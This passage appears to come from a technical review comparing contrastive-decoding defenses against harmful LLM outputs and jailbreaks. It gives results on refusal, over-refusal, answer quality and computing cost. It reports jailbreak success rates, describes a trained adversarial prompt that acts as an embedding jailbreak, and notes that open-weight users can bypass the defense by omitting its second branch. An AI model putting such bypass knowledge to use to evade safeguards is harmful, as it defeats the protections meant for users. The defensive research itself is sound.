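The worst combination used the null prompt on the safe side and subtracted the Adversarial Prompt. Its harmless rates were between 15% and 19% on Llama-2 and between 10% and 23% on Llama-3. Zhang and colleagues explain that an uncensored model is unsafe under both prompts, so the contrast between the two runs is weak.

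The subtraction rule makes this more precise. Suppose compliance leads refusal by g_safe logits on the safe side and by g_reverse under the reverse prompt. After the subtraction, its lead is

$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \alpha\, g_{\text{reverse}}$$

The model refuses only if g_reverse is larger than g_safe/α, which at α = 0.5 means more than twice g_safe. If an uncensored model with no system prompt gives "Sure" a 4-logit lead over "Sorry", the Adversarial Prompt has to widen that lead to more than 8, or odds of about 3,000 to 1. If a safe prompt has already cut the lead to 0.4, a lead of just over 0.8 under the reverse prompt is enough. So the safe side must already favor refusal or come close to it, because the subtraction can't easily produce a refusal that the safe side makes very unlikely.

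An earlier method did succeed in subtracting a trained negative prompt from an unprompted model. In *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments to steer GPT-2-large away from toxic language. They used no safe prompt or non-toxic training data. For each harmless opening, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the toxicity of the worst one. The average of these worst scores fell from 0.527 to 0.254, compared with 0.314 for DExperts.

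They subtracted probabilities instead of logits:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p + 5\,(p - p_{\text{toxic}}) = 6p - 5p_{\text{toxic}}$$

The rule sets negative results to zero, so it bans every token that is more than 1.2 times as likely under the toxic prompt as under the ordinary model. To keep the text plausible, the method picks only from the ordinary model's most likely tokens, which together make up 90% of the probability.

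The difference in tasks probably explains why this worked. GPT-2 was continuing harmless sentences, and its likely next words nearly always included some that weren't toxic, so removing the toxic ones left good alternatives. An uncensored chat model normally complies with harmful requests, and refusals may not be among its likely responses.

### How far does the Safeguarding Prompt get alone?

If the Safeguarding Prompt works well by itself, the second run may not be worth doing. Zhao and colleagues tested the prompt alone on the two uncensored Llama models, but they report the results only in a bar chart, without the numbers. In the chart, the Safeguarding Prompt does better than the written safe prompt but worse than the full method.

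They also varied the contrast weight α from 0 to 1 on the same models and three benchmarks. The harmless rate rose at first and then fell, which they attribute to the suppression of good candidate tokens. They recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5. At α = 0 the reverse prompt has no effect, so that end of the curve should show the Safeguarding Prompt alone. The lowest harmless rate marked on the charts is 0.7 for two benchmarks and 0.8 for HarmfulQA. If the curves start at α = 0, the Safeguarding Prompt alone must score about 70% or more on Llama-2, where the written safe prompt scored between 36% and 52%.

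Zheng and colleagues have better evidence on single prompts, from eight chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. They trained the Llama-2 safe prompt in two ways. The first was ordinary prompt tuning, which raises the likelihood of example answers. Its loss resembles the Safeguarding Prompt's loss without the unlikelihood term. For the second, they estimated the direction in the model's internal state along which refusal becomes more likely. They then trained the prompt to move the state in that direction for harmful requests and in the opposite direction for harmless ones.

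On AdvBench, the models complied with 49.4% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 10.3% with the written one. Ordinary prompt tuning lowered this to 6.8%, and the second method lowered it to 1.4%. Training changed the prompt so little that when Zheng and colleagues looked up the nearest real token for each trained vector, they recovered almost exactly the original prompt.

Both groups tested the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct on AdvBench. Zheng and colleagues reduced its compliance from 62% to 6% with one trained prompt and one run. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding raised its harmless rate from 83% to 96%. The starting points differ so much because Zheng and colleagues drew 20 random answers to each request and used a different judge, so we can't tell which method is better. The 2026 version of the paper doesn't compare the two methods directly, and Bi and colleagues don't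 compare their hand-written PromptCD prompts with Adversarial Contrastive Decoding.

### Comparisons with other defenses

The 2026 version adds tests of four other defenses on the uncensored Llama models. Among them, In-Context Defense puts examples of refusals into the prompt, Self-Reminder adds a reminder to answer responsibly, and Safety Tuning trains the model's weights on a mix of safety and general examples.

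The fourth, *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), is also a contrastive method. It uses an expert, which is a copy of the model fine-tuned to refuse. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, it subtracts the original model's probabilities from the expert's, multiplies the difference by three, and adds the result to the original probabilities. It decodes the rest of the answer normally.

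The table averages the harmless rates on the same three benchmarks, in percent, with the untrained null-prompt contrast for comparison.

| Defense | Llama-2-uncensored | Llama-3-uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Contrastive Decoding | 94.7 | 99.3 |
| Null prompt subtracted | 87.7 | 91.0 |
| Safety Tuning | 83.7 | 93.7 |
| SafeDecoding | 76.0 | 92.0 |
| In-Context Defense | 70.7 | 86.0 |
| Self-Reminder | 60.7 | 85.0 |

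Zhang and colleagues say that SafeDecoding did worse because the original models were poorly aligned, so the expert wasn't safe enough to provide a strong contrast. This is plausible because Xu and colleagues train the expert on the original model's own answers to 36 harmful requests, keeping only the refusals. A model that seldom refuses supplies few examples, and perhaps poor ones. Xu and colleagues designed SafeDecoding to protect models that can already refuse from jailbreaks, so uncensored models are an unfavorable test of it.

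Zhang and colleagues also tried Adversarial Contrastive Decoding on two models trained with RLHF, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the safe prompt alone, both scored 98% to 100% on each of the three benchmarks. The full method brought all six scores to 100%, which amounts to three more harmless answers out of 600. These models evidently handle plain harmful requests too well for such tests to show whether the defense helps them.

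### Jailbreaks

Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on AdvBench requests preceded by one of two known jailbreak prompts. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding raised the harmless rate from 21% to 75% against one prompt and from 44% to 96% against the other. The model had little room to improve on plain requests, so the defense may be more useful against attacks than the main test suggests.

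However, the test is small and its only comparison is with the safe prompt. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from training the prompts, and how much would remain if the null prompt replaced the Adversarial Prompt. Both attacks were also fixed texts that predate the defense, so we don't know how well it would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

Zhao and colleagues say the improvement comes about because the Adversarial Prompt is itself a jailbreak, in the form of embeddings. The prompt could help an attacker get harmful answers from the same model, so anyone who deploys the defense has to keep it secure.

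## What do these defenses cost in needless refusals, answer quality and computing?

Zhong and colleagues report no results for 250 harmless prompts in ROSE's test data. These are the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). They superficially resemble dangerous requests. For example, one asks about good ways of killing time at an airport. ROSE made the Alpaca models refuse more of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but without results for the safe ones, we can't tell whether the models had become better at recognizing harm or just refused more of everything.

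The subtraction rule can make a model refuse a harmless request, or it can leave the model still answering. Suppose someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program, and compliance leads refusal by 1 logit under the safe prompt. The reverse prompt, which tells the model to obey, might raise that lead to 4. At α = 0.5, the new lead is 1 − 2 = −1, and the model refuses. A request for a cake recipe might have leads of 8 and 9, which leaves 3.5, so the model still answers. Harmless requests that look harmful are therefore most at risk, because the safe prompt has already reduced the lead for compliance. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding trains its prompts with a loss that includes a term for harmless requests, which should limit this effect.

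### Over-refusal in independent tests

Dang and colleagues ran the missing test for needless refusals on newer models, using XSTest's safe prompts and 300 similar ones from OKTest. GPT-4o judged whether each answer had substance. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Model | XSTest, undefended | XSTest, ROSE | OKTest, undefended | OKTest, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 8.7 |
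| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8 | 17.2 | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The largest increase in needless refusals is 26 out of 300, for Gemma on OKTest. Needless refusals fell slightly on Qwen2.5-7B, where ROSE hardly improved protection against jailbreaks. But ROSE also adds a safe prompt, which can cause needless refusals even without the subtraction.

Si and colleagues tested the safe prompt both alone and as part of ROSE. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 refused 9% of harmless XSTest prompts with no defense, 23% with the safe prompt and 12% with ROSE. The subtraction thus removed most of the over-refusal that the safe prompt had caused. Unfortunately, it also removed refusals of harmful requests. These are the percentages refused out of 200 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests:

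| Model | Undefended | Safe prompt only | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 67.5 | 90.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.5 | 97.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.0 | 97.5 | 70.0 |

ROSE did worse than its own safe prompt on all four models, and worse than no defense on both Llama 3.1 models. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on Alpaca. Si and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot" to count refusals, so they may have missed some unusually worded refusals, but that probably doesn't explain a drop of 27.5 points.

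They suspect that unsafe answers are especially hard to elicit from Llama 3. That could make the defense backfire, because a well-trained model may refuse more firmly when a prompt tells it to ignore the law. Suppose refusal leads compliance by 3 logits under the safe prompt and by 8 under the reverse prompt. Subtracting half of the second lead from the first leaves compliance ahead by 1. Nobody has published the logits that would confirm this.

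The same study also tested two kinds of jailbreak, with more favorable results. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN attacks succeeded 71% of the time with no defense, 52.5% with the safe prompt and 21.5% with ROSE. GCG attacks succeeded less often with the safe prompt alone (5.5%) than with ROSE (14%). The results for Mistral follow the same pattern.

### Using contrast to reduce refusals

Self-CD, which Shi, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses contrastive decoding to make a model refuse less. It runs the model with and without a system prompt that stresses safety and treats the difference between the two outputs as the model's tendency to refuse. It then subtracts that difference for every request, including harmful ones.

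Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Please refuse to answer me!*, proposed choosing separately for each request whether to steer the model toward or away from refusal. Their method, Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (AdaCD), has the same initials as Adversarial Contrastive Decoding but a different purpose. It runs the model first without a system prompt and then with the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" It subtracts the first run's logits from the second's and applies a softmax, which gives a distribution concentrated on refusal tokens. At each of the first ten tokens, AdaCD multiplies this distribution by 4.5 and either adds it to the second run's probabilities or subtracts it from them.

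It adds the distribution only if the request passes two tests:

- The refusing run's top token must rank high enough in the plain run. The score is 1 divided by its rank, and the threshold is 0.9. Second place scores only 0.5, so in practice both runs must have the same top token.
- The plain run must be nearly as confident as the refusing run. Its highest probability must be at least 0.9 times the refusing run's highest.

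The second test catches hesitant refusals, in which the refusing run's top token has a probability of about 68% or less. When asked how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, Qwen3-8B gave "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 60.8%. After the subtraction, the top token was "Kill", which had started at 0.87%, and the model explained how to play the game. A confident but mistaken refusal would pass both tests, and the method would reinforce it.

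Qi and colleagues compared both methods on three sets of harmless requests (XSTest, OKTest and OR-Bench) and three sets of harmful ones. These are the average percentages refused:

| Model | Harmless, undefended | Harmless, Self-CD | Harmless, AdaCD | Harmful, undefended | Harmful, Self-CD | Harmful, AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 99.3 | 91.5 | 99.1 |
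| Gemma-2-9B | 41.2 | 36.5 | 33.0 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 99.4 | 93.4 | 99.7 |

Self-CD lowered over-refusal but let through 5 to 8 points more harmful requests. AdaCD avoided nearly all of that increase. Its results depend on choosing when to add the refusal distribution and when to subtract it. When Qi and colleagues always added it, the models refused 48.0% of harmless requests on average, compared with 29.5% undefended and 19.2% with AdaCD. Always subtracting it lowered this to 14.8% but reduced refusals of harmful requests to 97.5%. Much of the drop in over-refusal came from the confidence test. Without it, Llama-3 refused 65.0% of the OR-Bench requests, almost as many as the 67.2% it refused undefended.

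The harmful requests in this experiment were plain ones, not jailbreaks, and all three models already refused them. AdaCD's design suggests that it would do badly against a successful jailbreak. If an attack gets the plain run to start with "Sure", the two runs disagree, so the method subtracts the refusal distribution and makes compliance more likely. The same would happen on the uncensored models that gained most from Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, so AdaCD can reduce the side effects of safety training but can't replace it.

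### Answer quality

Zhong and colleagues found no loss of general ability with ROSE. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Alpaca-7B's accuracy went from 47.7% to 47.9% and Vicuna-7B's from 43.8% to 43.9%. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to ordinary instructions, Alpaca-7B's win rate rose from 37.27% to 43.23% and Vicuna-7B's from 48.20% to 52.80%. Zhong and colleagues think the reverse prompt brings out poor answers as well as harmful ones. This is plausible because the prompt describes an unhelpful and dishonest assistant. It is also consistent with Alpaca-7B's large gain from Instructive Decoding.

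Zhao and colleagues tested how Adversarial Contrastive Decoding affects answer quality in three models, using 100 instructions per dataset. The averages changed little, but Guanaco-7B's win rate on one dataset fell from 0.92 to 0.85. This 7-point drop could be chance, since its standard error is about 4.5 points if the two sets of answers were independent samples. With so few instructions, the test could detect only a large loss of quality.

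Dang and colleagues got a very different result for ROSE on AlpacaEval. ROSE's win rate against the undefended model, where 50% means equal quality, was 2.81% on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.03% on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.98% on Gemma-2-9B. Self-CD did equally badly. The judge found that most answers to the harmless XSTest and OKTest prompts had substance, so the answers can't all have been nonsense. They may have started well and deteriorated later, or the baselines may have been set up incorrectly.

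Si and colleagues' results are between these extremes. They had a judge model score answers to MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, from 1 to 10. They also used MMLU, which is scored as a percentage.

| Model | MT-Bench, undefended | MT-Bench, safe prompt | MT-Bench, ROSE | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, safe prompt | MMLU, ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 8.18 | 7.84 | 7.16 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
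| Llama-2-7B-chat | 6.96 | 5.88 | 6.68 | 23.7 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.50 | 7.85 | 7.81 | 45.4 | 28.4 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.95 | 8.94 | 8.29 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 48.8 |

The subtraction lowered MT-Bench scores by about 0.7 on Mistral and the 70B Llama, raised them on Llama-2, and made no real difference on Llama-3.1-8B. These scores are hard to reconcile with win rates of 1% to 3%, so ROSE probably doesn't ruin answers in general. On MMLU, the safe prompt accounted for all of the loss on the three smaller models. On the 70B model, it cost 8.1 points and the subtraction another 6.9. (Llama-2 scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so its MMLU results tell us nothing.)

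ROSE raised all four models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, by 3 to 14 points over the undefended model, but lowered their accuracy on BBQ, which tests for stereotyped assumptions. Mistral's BBQ accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 67.7%, and the safe prompt alone accounted for about half of that drop.

The study's watermarking test also bears on answer quality. The watermark secretly favors a "green" subset of tokens so that software can later recognize the text as machine-written. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the share of green tokens was 35.5% without ROSE and 80.3% with it, which Si and colleagues count as an improvement because the watermark is easier to detect. However, ROSE shrinks the gaps between logits wherever the two prompts agree, the same flattening that disturbs sampling. If the software adds the bonus for green tokens after the subtraction, the bonus will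 override the model's own choice more often. Other tools that adjust logits by a fixed amount would presumably also need new settings.

These tests don't cover some important uses. MMLU only requires choosing among options, and AlpacaEval mostly asks for fairly short answers. The ROSE paper has no separate results for long documents, computer code or sampled output. A single bad token can break a program, and the chance of producing one grows with length. When Qi and colleagues removed the plausibility cutoff from AdaCD, one model answered the airport question with "Airort delays K". ROSE subtracts much less strongly than AdaCD, but it has no cutoff.

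### Computing time

ROSE and Adversarial Contrastive Decoding need two forward passes, or runs through the network, for each new token, while ordinary decoding needs one. Both papers acknowledge the extra computation as a limitation.

ROSE roughly doubles the time a model takes to generate each token. Si and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B took 8.62 seconds to write an average of 323.5 tokens without a defense and 19.31 seconds to write 355.6 with ROSE, which works out to about 27 and 54 milliseconds per token. The ratio is between 1.96 and 2.04 on all four models, including the 70B model, which slowed from about 102 to 204 milliseconds per token. Qi and colleagues measured a similar slowdown for Self-CD, which took 1.98 to 2.08 times the normal time per token.

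Processing both branches together could keep the user's wait from doubling. When a graphics processor writes one answer at a time, it spends most of each step reading the model's weights from memory. With the two branches in one batch, it reads the weights only once per step, so each token may take only slightly longer. The measured doubling suggests that Si and colleagues ran the branches one after the other, as the ROSE pseudocode does.

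Batching helps much less on a busy server, which already combines requests from many users. The second branch takes a slot in the batch that another user's request could have used. The server can therefore handle roughly half as many requests at once, and the cost of serving each answer about doubles, even if each user notices little delay.

AdaCD avoids most of this extra computing by contrasting only the first ten tokens, which made generation 2% to 5% slower on average. Extending the contrast to the whole answer lowered over-refusal by about one point at most, which supports the idea that most of the useful contrast comes at the start. A version of ROSE that stopped contrasting after ten tokens might keep much of its effect with little slowdown, but the ROSE paper doesn't test this.

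### Memory and access

A model keeps a key-value cache, which stores two vectors per layer for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, each token takes

$$32 \times 2 \times 4096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 524{,}288 \text{ bytes} = 0.5 \text{ MiB}$$

The cache for a 500-token conversation takes 250 MiB, and the second branch needs another cache of the same size. The branches can't share a cache even for the user's request, because each token's stored vectors depend on everything before it, and the system prompts differ. A server can compute the caches for the two system prompts once and reuse them for all users, but it must process the request and the answer separately in each branch.

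The extra memory is small compared with the model's weights, which take about 13 GiB at 16 bits and need only one copy. Si and colleagues found that ROSE raised peak memory on Llama-2-7B by about 1,000 MB, or 4%. Their model's size in memory suggests they used 32-bit numbers, which make the cache twice as large as 16-bit numbers do. The extra memory matters more with many users. A server with 24 GiB free for caches could hold about 98 conversations of 500 tokens without the defense, or 49 with it. Newer models often have smaller caches. Llama-3-8B needs a quarter as much per token, though the defense still doubles it.

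A commercial interface that returns scores for only the few most likely tokens isn't enough for either defense, because a token may be missing from one of the two lists being compared. Adversarial Contrastive Decoding also needs to feed its soft prompts directly into the model as embeddings, and training those prompts requires gradients, so in practice only people who run the model themselves can use it.

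### Comparison with a newer defense

TERM, proposed by Dang and colleagues, needs only one run. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention while answering, compared with when it was reading the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, TERM shrinks or reverses one layer's contribution. AdaSteer, proposed by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, instead adds vectors to the model's internal state to push it toward refusing or complying. The table gives the average percentage of attacks blocked across seven kinds of jailbreak, then the average percentage of harmless requests refused.

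| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 / 5.6 | 41.4 / 5.0 | 30.3 / 13.7 |
| Self-CD | 55.0 / 6.3 | 37.6 / 4.0 | 31.6 / 14.8 |
| ROSE | 79.9 / 9.5 | 45.0 / 3.0 | 50.9 / 18.3 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 / 2.1 | 91.7 / 8.9 | 85.9 / 7.2 |
| TERM | 97.0 / 1.4 | 98.4 / 0.6 | 89.3 / 6.8 |

TERM blocked more attacks than ROSE and refused fewer harmless requests on all three models. It kept 94.3% of the undefended model's speed on Llama-3.1-8B, and its AlpacaEval win rates were close to 50%. ROSE was slower in the same speed test, but its speed is shown only in a chart, without an exact figure. TERM is Dang and colleagues' own method, and ROSE's very low AlpacaEval scores suggest that their version of it may not represent the original well. Even so, ROSE would have to do far better on Qwen and Gemma to match TERM.

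Newer models may also have less need for such a defense. Qwen3.5-9B blocked 94.6% of the same kinds of attack without a defense, a higher rate than any of the three older models reached with ROSE.

### Attackers who adapt

The papers on ROSE, Adversarial Contrastive Decoding and TERM don't test attackers who know about the defense and adapt to it, and neither do Si and colleagues. Si and colleagues measured how well existing attacks carried over to the defended models. Dang and colleagues used the same attacks against every defense and left adaptive attacks to future work.

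The published block rates are therefore probably optimistic. An attack tuned to an undefended model may fail only because the defense changes the output, and an attacker who can query the defended system could adjust the attack to that change. Bypassing the defense is even easier with an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the second branch.
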